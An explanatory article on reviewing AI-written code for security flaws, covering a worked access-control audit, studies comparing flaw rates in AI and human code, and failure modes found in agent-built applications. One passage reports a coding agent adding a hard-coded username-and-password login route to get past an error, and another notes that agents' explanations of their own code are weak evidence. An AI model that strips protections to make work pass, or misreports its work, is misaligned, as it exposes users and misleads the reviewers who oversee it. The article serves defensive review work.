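# Reviewing AI-written code for security flaws, and why the skill serves both defenders and attackers

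## What does a security reviewer of code do?

A security reviewer reads a program's source code to find mistakes that would let somebody misuse the program. For decades, people wrote nearly all of that code and other people reviewed it. AI systems now write much of the new code, so reviewers spend an increasing share of their time on *AI-written code*, which is code that a language model produced mostly or wholly, even if a person edited it later. Much of it comes from *coding agents*, AI systems that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human direction. Some people build a whole application by describing it to an agent and read little or none of the resulting code, which programmers call *vibe coding*.

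### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a button in the wrong place. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner meant to forbid, such as handing over another person's records. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so users have no update to install.

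Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) distinguishes hazard from risk. A web server may contain code that looks dangerous in isolation, but nobody can exploit the flaw if the network settings or some other layer keep outsiders from sending harmful data to that code. A reviewer has to work out whether anyone can exploit the flaw, which often takes longer than spotting the suspicious line.

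A program can also pass every functional test and still be insecure. Functional tests check that a program does what it should, such as opening an account for the right password and refusing the wrong one. A secure program must never do certain things, whatever anyone sends it, and hardly any team lists all of them. Suppose a login form passes both password tests but treats certain text in the name field as a command to the database. The tests miss this flaw, called an *injection*, because the testers only typed names in that field.

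Such flaws are common. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a largely volunteer organisation that publishes free security guidance. Its *Code Review Guide*, whose second edition appeared in 2017, reports that the project's team had performed thousands of application reviews over ten years and found vulnerabilities in every non-trivial application.

### Code review and security audit

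In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The change usually arrives as a *pull request*, a submission to the shared code base that colleagues can comment on, approve or send back. The reviewer checks whether the change works, whether the next person will understand it, whether the author tested it, and whether it is secure. What OWASP calls secure code review puts security first, and people with the right training read riskier code more closely.

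In a *security audit*, a reviewer searches a whole program for vulnerabilities from an attacker's point of view. New submissions don't trigger an audit. Some organisations run one every year, and others run one when they suspect that a flaw they have already found is repeated elsewhere in the code.

Someone reviewing a pull request looks at the lines the author changed, so they can easily miss a safety check the author forgot to add. An auditor can notice a missing check much more easily, because they start from what the program has to protect and look for the code that protects it.

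Audits are slow, though, and even light review adds up. OWASP calculates that an extra 15 minutes a week for each of 5,000 developers comes to 1,250 hours a week, or about 30 more full-time staff. Companies therefore review riskier changes more closely. A change to the code that handles passwords may need three reviewers, including a security specialist, while a change to the colour of a heading gets a quick look.

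### An audit, step by step

Imagine an internet provider whose customers log in to read their bills online. The web address of each bill ends in the invoice number, say 1041. A customer who changes that number to 1042 sees another customer's bill.

An auditor new to the program begins by learning what it protects. Talking to the developers works better than reading the design documents, which OWASP says are well out of date in most projects and almost never contain the right security information. In this case, the auditor learns that invoices hold names, home addresses and amounts, and that customers are allowed to see only their own invoices, a rule that may not appear anywhere in the code.

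Next the auditor lists the places where outside data enters the program. In a large program these include web forms, cookies, uploaded files, replies from other services and settings on the machine. The billing page has two: the cookie that identifies the customer and the invoice number in the web address. The customer's browser sends both, so the customer can alter them.

The auditor then follows each piece of data to the point where the program does something sensitive with it. Security people call this source-to-sink analysis, the source being the input and the sink being, for example, a database query. For the invoice number the whole path takes four lines, given here in simplified form:

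```
customer = require_login(request)
number   = request.address["invoice"]
invoice  = database.find_invoice(id = number)
show(invoice)
```

The first line turns away anyone who has not logged in and stores the visitor's identity in `customer`. The second takes the invoice number from the web address, the third fetches the matching invoice and the fourth displays it. `customer` is never used after the first line, which is the sign of a flaw even though nothing looks broken.

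The billing page checks who the user is but not whether that user may see the requested invoice. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, calls the first check authentication and the second authorization in its *CWE Glossary*. The page's flaw is a type of *broken access control*, a missing or faulty check on who may see or change something.

The mistake is easy to make because the page links customers only to their own invoices, and a developer can assume that this stops them from opening anyone else's. MITRE's *CWE-639*, the public entry for this type of flaw, gives a similar example. The programmer has protected the database query against injection, but the program still displays any invoice to anyone who requests it, so a reviewer looking only for injection would approve the code.

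Now the auditor has to confirm the suspicion. The auditor sets up two made-up customers on a test copy of the site, logs in as one, and requests the other's bill. Sometimes another layer of the system blocks the request, which makes the flaw less urgent. It is still worth fixing, because somebody may later change that other layer.

Severity combines the chance of misuse with the damage it would do. This flaw rates high because any customer could use it without special tools, and it exposes every customer's invoices. It would rate higher if it let people alter invoices as well as read them. MITRE also rates the likelihood of exploitation as high for this type of weakness in general.

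The repair takes a few words in the third line:

```
invoice  = database.find_invoice(id = number, owner = customer)
```

The database now returns an invoice only if it belongs to the person asking, and otherwise the page can show a message that no such invoice exists. Replacing 1041 with a long random number would make other people's invoice numbers harder to guess, but the check would still be missing. MITRE recommends verifying permission every time data is accessed, so the auditor also looks for the same mistake on the pages for receipts and contact details. The developers add a missing test, in which one customer requests another's invoice and the program must refuse. An outsider who found the flaw would normally follow *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the maker privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing.

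### Static analysis and false positives

No one can read millions of lines this way, so reviewers use *static analysis*, which automatically checks code for known flaw patterns without running it. The simplest tools search for risky phrases. Better ones trace data from source to sink, as the auditor did by hand. Once these tools have a pattern, they can find every place it occurs.

They also report *false positives*, which are apparent flaws that turn out not to be real, for instance because a check in another file has already made the data safe. Someone experienced has to check each report, and OWASP warns that anyone hoping to automate secure review entirely will be disappointed.

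The bigger weakness, in the guide's view, is that such tools miss flaws in business logic, meaning violations of rules that belong to the organisation and not to the programming language. The invoice flaw looks like a clear case, yet MITRE rates the effectiveness of static analysis against it as high, while adding that the tools find some instances. The two judgements are less far apart than they seem. A tool can easily notice that a number from the address reaches a database query with no permission check on the way. What it can't tell from the pattern is whether that matters. On a public catalogue page the same four lines, minus the login, would be perfectly correct, since everyone may look at every product. (The OWASP guide also predates language models that can read code, so its verdict applies to the older, pattern-matching tools.)

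### The CWE list and the OWASP Top 10

Reviewers need common names for the flaws they find, and most of these names come from two classifications. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a detailed catalogue of types of mistake. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Newcomers often confuse CWE numbers with CVE numbers. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in one product. The invoice flaw is an example of CWE-639. If a real billing product had this flaw and it became public, that case would get its own CVE number.

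Nobody can keep 956 types in mind, so shorter lists exist. One is a yearly ranking, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). It includes CWE-639. The other common classification, the OWASP Top 10, covers web applications and is much coarser. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts 248 CWE types into ten categories, with broken access control first and injection fifth.

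OWASP bases the ranking on test data from more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had an access-control weakness, slightly fewer than the 3.80% for cryptographic failures, which rank fourth, but OWASP also considers how easily attackers can use a flaw and how much harm follows. It picks only eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners, because the data largely reflect what the industry can test automatically. The access-control figure is therefore probably too low, because such flaws often depend on rules that a tool can't detect.

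### When a coding agent is the author

Reviewers of human-written code rely on more than the code itself. They can ask the author why a check is missing. They can also read the record of earlier reviews, which OWASP values as a history of why colleagues restructured a query or rejected a design. Hurried programmers leave traces, such as a copied block with the old names still in it or a note to come back later, and an experienced reviewer slows down at those places.

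Much new code now comes without these aids. The software company JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they reported that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares exceed 100% because people chose from ranges.) DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), which uses data from more than 400 companies, gives a similar figure of 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% one quarter earlier.

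Both numbers are developers' own estimates, and nobody has measured the share of code AI writes across the whole industry, as EconoTimes points out in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Around half is a fair estimate for professional work, but the share varies widely. Google's chief executive gave the 75% figure in April 2026, for code that engineers then approve. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that the head of Anthropic's coding tool put his own share at 100%. By contrast, JetBrains classed about 23% of developers as still writing most of their code by hand.

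It is harder for a reviewer to find out why code was written a certain way when an AI agent wrote it. The agent will give a fluent answer if asked why it left out a check, but unless someone kept a record of the session, that answer is based on rereading the finished code and is poor evidence of how the code was written. The person who instructed the agent can still explain what the page is for and who should see what, but may never have read the faulty line. Aitel and Geer argue that existing security guidelines, including OWASP's, assume predictable human coders and clear accountability. They propose recording the models and prompts behind each piece of software, which would preserve some of the history that is otherwise lost.

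Style becomes a worse guide too, since AI-written code tends to look equally tidy whether or not it is safe. Paidi (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Code Fails Security Reviews 45% of the Time*, describes a junior developer who used an AI tool to build an administrators' dashboard in an afternoon. The dashboard passed its quality checks and looked competent in review. Six weeks later, a hired tester found that any logged-in user could see every customer's billing history by changing one number in the web address. A single second-hand anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported a 56% pass rate in security tests of more than 100 models.

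Reviewers also have more code to read. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that agents made individual programmers more productive but created a bottleneck at code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

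*Dual-use expertise* is knowledge that can protect or harm, depending on who holds it. Security review is an example because, as Aitel and Geer note, someone who finds a flaw by reading the code can then either fix it or write an exploit.

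## Is AI-written code less secure than human-written code?

Published estimates of how often AI-written code contains security flaws range from 12% of files to 56% of outputs. Many come from studies that tested no human-written code, so even a high figure can't establish that people make fewer mistakes than models. That comparison requires putting both kinds of code through the same test.

### The same functions, written twice

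Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran such a test on 507,044 functions from public Python and Java projects. (A function is a named piece of a program that does one job.) ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote their own version of every function from the programmer's short note explaining what it was for. The researchers then checked the original and the three AI-written versions for security problems with Semgrep, a static analysis tool.

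A year later, the same team published *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which added 280,518 functions in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Its Python and Java results come from the same data as the earlier paper, so they don't independently confirm that paper's findings. The table gives the share of functions in which Semgrep reported at least one security problem.

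| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 Turbo in Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B in C. In Python and Java every model did worse than the human programmers, although Qwen came very close in Python. In C the humans and models had similar results. Qwen's figure in C is low partly because about a sixth of its C functions were empty or too malformed for Semgrep to read.

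The models' code was also simpler and more repetitive. Their Python functions averaged 6.6 lines, compared with 12.8 for people's, had about half to two thirds as many branches, and reused a smaller vocabulary. The models often declared inputs that they never used. Pylint, a checker for ordinary defects, found about 213,000 unused inputs in Qwen's Python and 27,000 in the human code. People had bad habits too, such as writing tangled logic in Java. Overall, ChatGPT's Python had fewer than half as many ordinary defects as the human Python. So in these languages the models did worse than people on security, but not on code quality in general.

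Some of the security findings are fairly mild. DeepSeek's Java has a high figure, 19.6%, but 62% of its findings were either sensitive information written to log files or debugging code that should have been removed before release. Other findings are serious, such as injection into operating-system commands, which had 13,419 findings in ChatGPT's Python and 2,243 in the human code. Semgrep grades its findings by severity. In the top grades, DeepSeek's Java had 10.9 times as many findings as the human Java, ChatGPT's had 7.3 times as many, and Qwen's had 1.6 times as many.

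The pattern is reversed in C, where the human code had 13,565 findings in the top grades and the models had between 5,941 and 11,491 each. Half of all findings in the human C code were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there. All three models produced fewer buffer overflows but more race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

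### Flaws per function and flaws per line

The human-written C functions had more findings in total than those from gpt-oss, but they were also longer, averaging 26.4 lines compared with 14.5, and a longer function has more room for mistakes. Dividing Improta and colleagues' totals by these averages gives roughly 8 findings per thousand lines of human-written C and 12 per thousand for gpt-oss.

Human-written code still has more serious findings per line, at about 1.8 per thousand lines against 1.5 for AI-written code, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw counts. In Python, ChatGPT's code had about 1.6 times as many findings as the human code in total, and nearly three times as many per line.

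Neither way of counting is neutral. Counting flaws per function compares humans and models on the same tasks, but it can favour a model that avoids flaws by skipping the difficult parts. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. The researchers had no practical way to check whether nearly 800,000 functions worked, so a short function with no flaws would count in the model's favour even if it was useless.

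Counting flaws per line has the opposite problem, because it favors padded code. Adding a hundred harmless lines around one dangerous line lowers the rate without making the program safer.

### A newer model on harder tasks

Because the models in the table were old by 2026, Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May of that year, on 600 tasks from the same collection. The older models had written shorter functions than the humans, but Opus 4.8's were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C.

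Semgrep still flagged more of Claude's functions (30.2%) than human-written ones (22.7%). The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C (46.5% against 40.0%) and too small to be statistically reliable in Java (16.0% against 12.5%). For the most severe findings, the difference was significant only in Python, where they affected 7.5% of Claude's functions and 1.5% of the human-written ones.

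These percentages are high because the researchers chose difficult tasks. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings on it, with some type of flaw in common. The human version didn't have to meet any such condition, so the test favors tasks that models get wrong, and a newer model that has learned from similar code may well share the weakness. The test is good evidence that a 2026 model still makes some of the same kinds of mistakes as older ones. It doesn't estimate the gap between AI-written and human-written code in everyday use, and Improta and colleagues don't claim that it does.

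### Why a share of all flaws is not a rate

Results from real projects seem at first to differ. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied changes made between 2022 and mid-2025 to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They also collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities and tried to determine whether a person or an AI had introduced each flaw. People had introduced over 75% of them.

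That share of all flaws means little without knowing how much of the code AI and people each wrote. Suppose AI introduced 20% of a program's flaws and people introduced the other 80%. If AI wrote 10% of the lines, its rate of flaws per line would be more than twice the human rate. If it wrote 40% of the lines, its rate would be less than half the human rate.

Wang and colleagues estimate that AI's share of files ranges from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript, a language common in web development. AI's share of the vulnerabilities is lower, at below 25%, but this doesn't show that AI-written code is safer. The estimate counts files rather than lines of code, and AI's share was highest in documentation, which rarely contains a vulnerability. A flaw published in 2024 may also be in code that somebody wrote long before AI tools existed.

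A more basic difficulty is that nobody recorded which files an AI wrote. Wang and colleagues built a detector to guess, and it was right on about 72% of their test files. Their reported scores imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written. If it made errors at that rate on real projects, a project with no AI-written code would appear to be 29% AI-written. The study's figures for Java and C, 25% and 27%, are both lower.

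So the detector can't reliably tell a project with a good deal of AI-written code from one with none. The study's estimate that AI's contribution was already 60–68% in 2022 is also hard to believe, since ChatGPT wasn't released until late that year.

AI also repaired many of the vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether its share of the repairs was larger than its share of the flaws introduced, because Wang and colleagues give incompatible accounts. In their comparison of languages, AI's share of the flaws introduced is larger in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. In their account of 2022, its share of the repairs is larger by three to five points throughout the year.

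Flaws attributed to AI and those attributed to people were almost equally severe, with medians of 7.0 and 7.1 on the standard ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI group over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human group. The real differences could be larger, because a detector that often confuses AI-written and human-written code will tend to make the two groups look alike.

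### Counting only the confirmed cases

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by the SSLab research group at Georgia Tech, counts a flaw only when there is clear evidence that an AI wrote the faulty code. By 24 March 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities) published since May 2025 and linked 78 CVE entries to AI tools. It rated 43 of these as high or critical. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody had tracked such cases before.

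The 78 advisories linked to AI are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 total, but that percentage can't show whether AI-written code is safer, because the remaining advisories are not known to concern human code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound and that his group could not detect AI involvement in the other cases. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Its makers appear to have vibe-coded much of it, but most traces of the AI tools are gone, and the group could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases.

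The tracker's monthly count rose from 6 new entries in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code or more people searching for flaws would raise the count even if the code's quality stayed the same. The tracker does show that some of these flaws get past the people and tools meant to stop them and end up in published software, which tests on isolated functions can't show.

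### Tests without human code

Three further studies tested only AI-written code and reported very different figures. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for files in which a comment credited an AI tool, and found at least one security weakness in 12.1% of the 7,117 files they could analyse. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven models for 3,500 pieces of code and reported vulnerabilities in 55.8%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is the source of the 56% pass rate mentioned earlier, which means a failure rate of about 44%. Veracode sells security testing tools, so it benefits when companies worry about their code.

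Much of the disagreement comes from which code the researchers tested. Schreiber and Tippe took whatever people had uploaded, which included plenty of code with little to attack. Blain and Noiseux wrote 100 requests in each of five areas where mistakes are dangerous. The requests were for ordinary programming jobs, but few programmers work only on tasks like password storage and memory allocation. The failure rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. The overall rate of 55.8% is the plain average of the five areas, so a different choice of areas would have produced a different overall rate.

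The same applies to Veracode, which tests four languages and four categories of vulnerability. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* reports that in the company's 2025 results, models passed 85.6% of the tests on cryptographic algorithms and 80.4% of those on SQL injection, the type of flaw in the login-form example. They passed only 13.5% for cross-site scripting, where user text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% for a similar problem in log files. The models' overall pass rate therefore depends heavily on which categories the test includes.

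### The choice of checker

The checking tool can affect the reported rate of flaws even more than the request does. Blain and Noiseux ran several tools on the same 250 outputs from an earlier round of their work. Their own tool, COBALT, flagged 64.8% of them, more than eight times the 7.6% that Semgrep and another common scanner, Bandit, flagged together.

Either COBALT raises too many false alarms or the ordinary scanners miss many flaws, and probably both are partly true. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, so they have a stake in the answer. But they have strong evidence for 1,055 of the findings in the main study, because a mathematical solver found a specific input that would trigger each fault. The remaining findings match a suspicious pattern, but nobody has proved that they are real flaws.

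A typical proven case is a function that multiplies two numbers to calculate how much memory it needs. If the result is too large for the computer to store, it wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory. The solver can prove that such an input exists, but it analyzes the function in isolation and places no limit on the input. In a finished program, an earlier check might reject such numbers, which is the difference between hazard and risk that Aitel and Geer describe. Blain and Noiseux ran seven selected examples, and six failed as predicted. In the seventh, Python itself blocked the problem.

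This also affects the comparison with human code, because Improta and colleagues relied on Semgrep. Semgrep misses some flaws and raises false alarms in both human and AI code, so the comparison is fairer than either percentage alone. But the errors only cancel out if they affect both equally. If a model tends to make a mistake that Semgrep can't detect, the comparison will make the model's code look more secure than it is.

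### Snippets, files and old models

Most of these tests examine a fragment without the program around it, so they can report flaws the program doesn't have and miss ones it does. A function that shows user text without cleaning it fails a cross-site scripting test, even though many web applications clean the text elsewhere. An isolated function can hardly contain the invoice flaw, because that flaw breaks a rule that belongs to the whole application. Short tests are therefore least able to measure broken access control, the category that OWASP ranks first.

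Schreiber and Tippe avoided this problem by using files from real projects, but they treated everything after the comment crediting an AI as AI-written. The first flaw was typically 43 lines after that comment, and much further in some files, so a person may have written some of the faulty code. People who credit an AI in a comment may also be unusual. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that many are students or beginners.

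Their files date from February 2024, and over 90% of them came from ChatGPT. The comparisons with human code share the weakness of age. When Improta and colleagues used gpt-oss instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 2,000 of the Python and Java functions, Semgrep flagged fewer of them in both languages.

The best-known figure in the field is older still. In 2021, researchers tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its output, as Cotroneo and colleagues recount. The scenarios covered 18 known types of weakness, so even then the figure didn't describe ordinary programming. It is now of historical interest, because Copilot at the time suggested the next few lines while a person typed, whereas coding agents now write whole features. Veracode's 44% comes from different tasks and flaws, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has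 changed in five years.

Veracode's own series is better evidence about the trend, since the company has kept its method consistent. The average pass rate has stayed close to 55%, even as models have become far better at programming. Large and small models alike scored between 51% and 53%, and models built for coding did no better than general ones. The newest results are more mixed. Six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%, while GPT-5.5 reached 68%, which still leaves a known type of flaw in nearly a third of tasks.

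### What can be said about rates

In short Python and Java functions, scanners flag AI-written code more often than human-written code. For the older models, the excess ranges from 3% (Qwen in Python) to six and a half times (DeepSeek in Java). In Java, the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen is larger than the gap between Qwen and the human programmers, so which model a team uses may matter more than whether it uses one. In C, the answer depends on whether one counts functions, lines or serious flaws.

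Claude Opus 4.8 still had about a third more flagged functions than people did, but the tasks were ones that earlier models had already got wrong. Models of that generation probably also have more flagged functions than people in ordinary Python, though we can't reasonably estimate how many more.

None of these studies gives a reliable vulnerability rate for complete programs. Measuring one would require projects that record whether a person or an AI wrote each line, and people to confirm that each reported flaw is real. The human-written and AI-written parts would also need to perform similar functions and go through the same review. Until someone does that, claims that AI code is "twice as vulnerable", or that it is safer, are guesses when applied to a whole application.

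Reviewers may face more flaws even if AI-written and human-written code turn out to have the same flaw rate. A team that uses agents to write twice as much code, with the same number of flaws per thousand lines, has twice as many flaws to catch.

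## What mistakes do coding agents make, and what must a reviewer look for?

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied complete applications instead of short functions. They audited 200 publicly accessible online applications built by coding agents, confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and traced how each one got into the code.

### 200 applications on the public internet

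Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with traces of either of two popular tools, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Lovable (a website where people build an application by describing it). They kept a project only if an AI had made the first commit (a saved change to the code) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. The median project had about 8,250 lines of code and took just over eight days from first commit to last. The 200 audited applications were a random sample of the 984 web applications that were live. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers confirmed each flaw by hand.

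The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), with a median of six among those 182. They rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high. Three categories made up 60.2% of the total: broken access control (28.6%), injection (16.8%) and authentication failures (14.8%). Applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws, compared with 12.4 in those with more than 20,000, but the smaller applications had nearly four times as many flaws per line.

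The 91% figure can't show that agents write worse applications than people do. Deng and colleagues audited no applications written by people, and OWASP's reviewers found flaws in every non-trivial application they reviewed. The sample is also limited to open-source web applications from two agents, typically built in a week or so and probably with little review. The main findings held for the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately, but they may not hold for other agents or for a company that reviews its agents' work.

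The audit is more useful as a catalogue of how flaws arise. Two researchers independently read the faulty code behind each flaw, along with its history and the comments around it, and then agreed on eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
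| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | 13 | 1.1% | not reported |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

People make most of these mistakes too. Deng and colleagues point out that ordinary teams also write temporary code and lose track of plans, but their requirement checks, code reviews and release checks catch some of the resulting problems. An agent can finish a whole application before anyone has taken any of these steps. The reviewer of AI-written code therefore spends less time looking for clumsy lines and more time looking for missing security checks, protection that covers only part of the program, and code that looks finished but protects nothing.

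### Checks that are absent

More than half of the flaws broke what Deng and colleagues call a hidden security rule, meaning one that nobody had stated. An agent could produce the invoice flaw this way if nobody mentioned that customers may see only their own bills. In one application from the audit, the agent put an outside service's reply into a web page without sanitizing it, so any code in the reply could run in a visitor's browser.

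For each feature, the reviewer asks which actions it must block and which line blocks each one. It helps to list these actions before reading the code, because nothing in the code shows where a check is missing.

Agents handle some unstated rules better than others. The security company Tenzai gave five agents identical prompts for three applications, with no security guidance. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that four of the five agents allowed shop orders for negative amounts, and three allowed products with a negative price. Yet none of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. A talk on the research at AppSec Day Israel (2026) attributed this to the agents' use of well-defined standard protections, which exist for those two flaws but not for a shop's own rules. The agents also left out almost every general defence that the prompts hadn't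 requested, such as a limit on login attempts.

Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports similar results for 28 applications. Injection was rare, and in the 27 small applications the agents' code usually stopped one user from editing another's post. Access-control flaws made up 11% of the flaws in those applications and 28% in the one large application, where someone who managed one discussion board could also edit others. That application was an older program that an AI had rewritten, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

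Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found injection flaws in 54% of the applications they audited. These were real projects that had often gone through dozens of changes, while Tenzai and Xint, which both sell security testing, mostly tested small programs commissioned for their tests. So a reviewer still has to check for injection flaws, but in a large application the permission rules deserve the most time.

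Sometimes the missing step is one that a person must take outside the code. One application in the audit exported its database to backup files and relied on its owner to keep those files out of the public project. The owner published them, exposing users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Deng and colleagues call this user-dependent security, because the application is safe only if somebody completes a step that an experienced developer would take for granted but a beginner may not know about. The reviewer asks what a person has to do outside the code before release, such as changing default passwords or updating third-party packages, and whether anyone has done it.

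IBM cites a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian, which found that commits made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as commits by people alone. This is one of the few direct comparisons with human work, but some of the difference may come from the inexperience of some users rather than from the agent.

### A sign-in page that never checked the password

Forgotten obligations are tasks that an agent marks as unfinished and nobody completes before release. They are uncommon, but 90% were serious, because the unfinished part is often the login or permission check. An agent works from the files and messages loaded for its current task, so a reminder in a file it doesn't open has no effect.

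One application in the audit had a sign-in route, the part of the program that handles login requests, that worked like this in simplified form:

```
email    = request.form["email"]
password = request.form["password"]
user     = database.find_user(email = email)
# To do: compare passwords once the users table stores them
log_in(user)
```

The first two lines take the email address and password from the login form, and the third finds the matching account. The fourth is a note for programmers, which the computer ignores. The fifth logs the visitor in without checking the password, so anyone who enters another user's email address gets into that user's account.

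The application's owner could easily miss this, because the page lets them in when they enter their own email address and password. Only an attempt with a wrong password reveals the problem.

A reviewer can find the flaw by searching the code for phrases such as "to do", "fix me" and "for now", then checking whether anyone has finished the postponed work. Even if somebody has deleted the note, the reviewer can still notice that the code never uses `password` after the second line, just as the invoice page never used `customer`. Reviewers can easily dismiss this clue in AI-written code because models leave many harmless inputs unused, as the comparison of Python functions showed.

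The repair takes more than one line because the users table has no column for passwords. The developers have to add that column, have existing users choose a password, store it in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, and refuse the login if the passwords don't match. They also add a test to check that a login with the wrong password fails. The reviewer then checks every other route that calls `log_in`, such as the one for resetting a password, for the same shortcut.

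Some developers record that their AI-written code is unfinished. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 code comments that mention both an AI tool and work still to do. Of these, 17 postponed testing and 17 concerned missing functionality. Reviewers can easily search for such comments, but a search won't find a check that an agent left out without a note.

### Protection in one place and not another

In another project, the agent added a check for an access key to a new group of routes. The check was correct, but 11 older routes kept working without it. Deng and colleagues call this incomplete change propagation. It also happens when an agent adds a new route without a check that all the older routes have.

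This mistake is easy to miss in a pull request because the unprotected routes are in code that the pull request doesn't change. The reviewer has to find where else the program does the same thing and see whether the same check runs there. A simple way is to list every route with the checks it runs.

Agents can also copy flaws from existing code into the code they write. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. When that code was less secure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, where agents built new web applications next to flawed ones. The share of solutions that were both correct and secure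 was only 3.4% lower than when agents built the application on its own.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their flawed solutions, the agents pointed to another place in the code in 76.5% of cases. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, but the experiment supports them. A reviewer who finds a flaw should therefore look for the code it came from and for later copies.

The same mistakes turn up in unrelated programs too. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts. Of the 17 kinds of flaw found, 9 appeared in code from all three chatbots. The study is small, and Claude Code, which reviewed the scripts, could report at most five findings for each. It reported five for all nine scripts, so the total of 45 doesn't measure how many flaws they contained.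 A team can still keep a list of its agent's recurring flaws and check new code against it, although an outsider could draw up the same list.

An agent may also remove protection to get something working. In one of the audited projects, an outside login service produced an error, and the agent added a second login route, with a username and password written into the code, to get the application working again. Deng and colleagues call such cases function-fix side effects. The repair looks successful because the error is gone. For every bug fix, the reviewer asks what the failing part protected and whether anything still protects it. Fixes for failed logins and blocked requests deserve the closest reading.

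### Code that looks finished

One application in the audit stored its users' access tokens in the browser. These tokens work like temporary passwords for another service. Before storing them, the application passed them through a function called `encrypt`, which only converted them to base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The agent had described this as good enough for a demo.

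Deng and colleagues call this demo-oriented design. It differs from a forgotten obligation because the weak part was in the design from the start and nobody planned to replace it. Programmers who write a fake encryption function for a demo normally know it's fake, but the owner of a vibe-coded application may never read more of the function than its name, `encrypt`. The reviewer opens each protective function and checks whether it would stop someone who had read the code.

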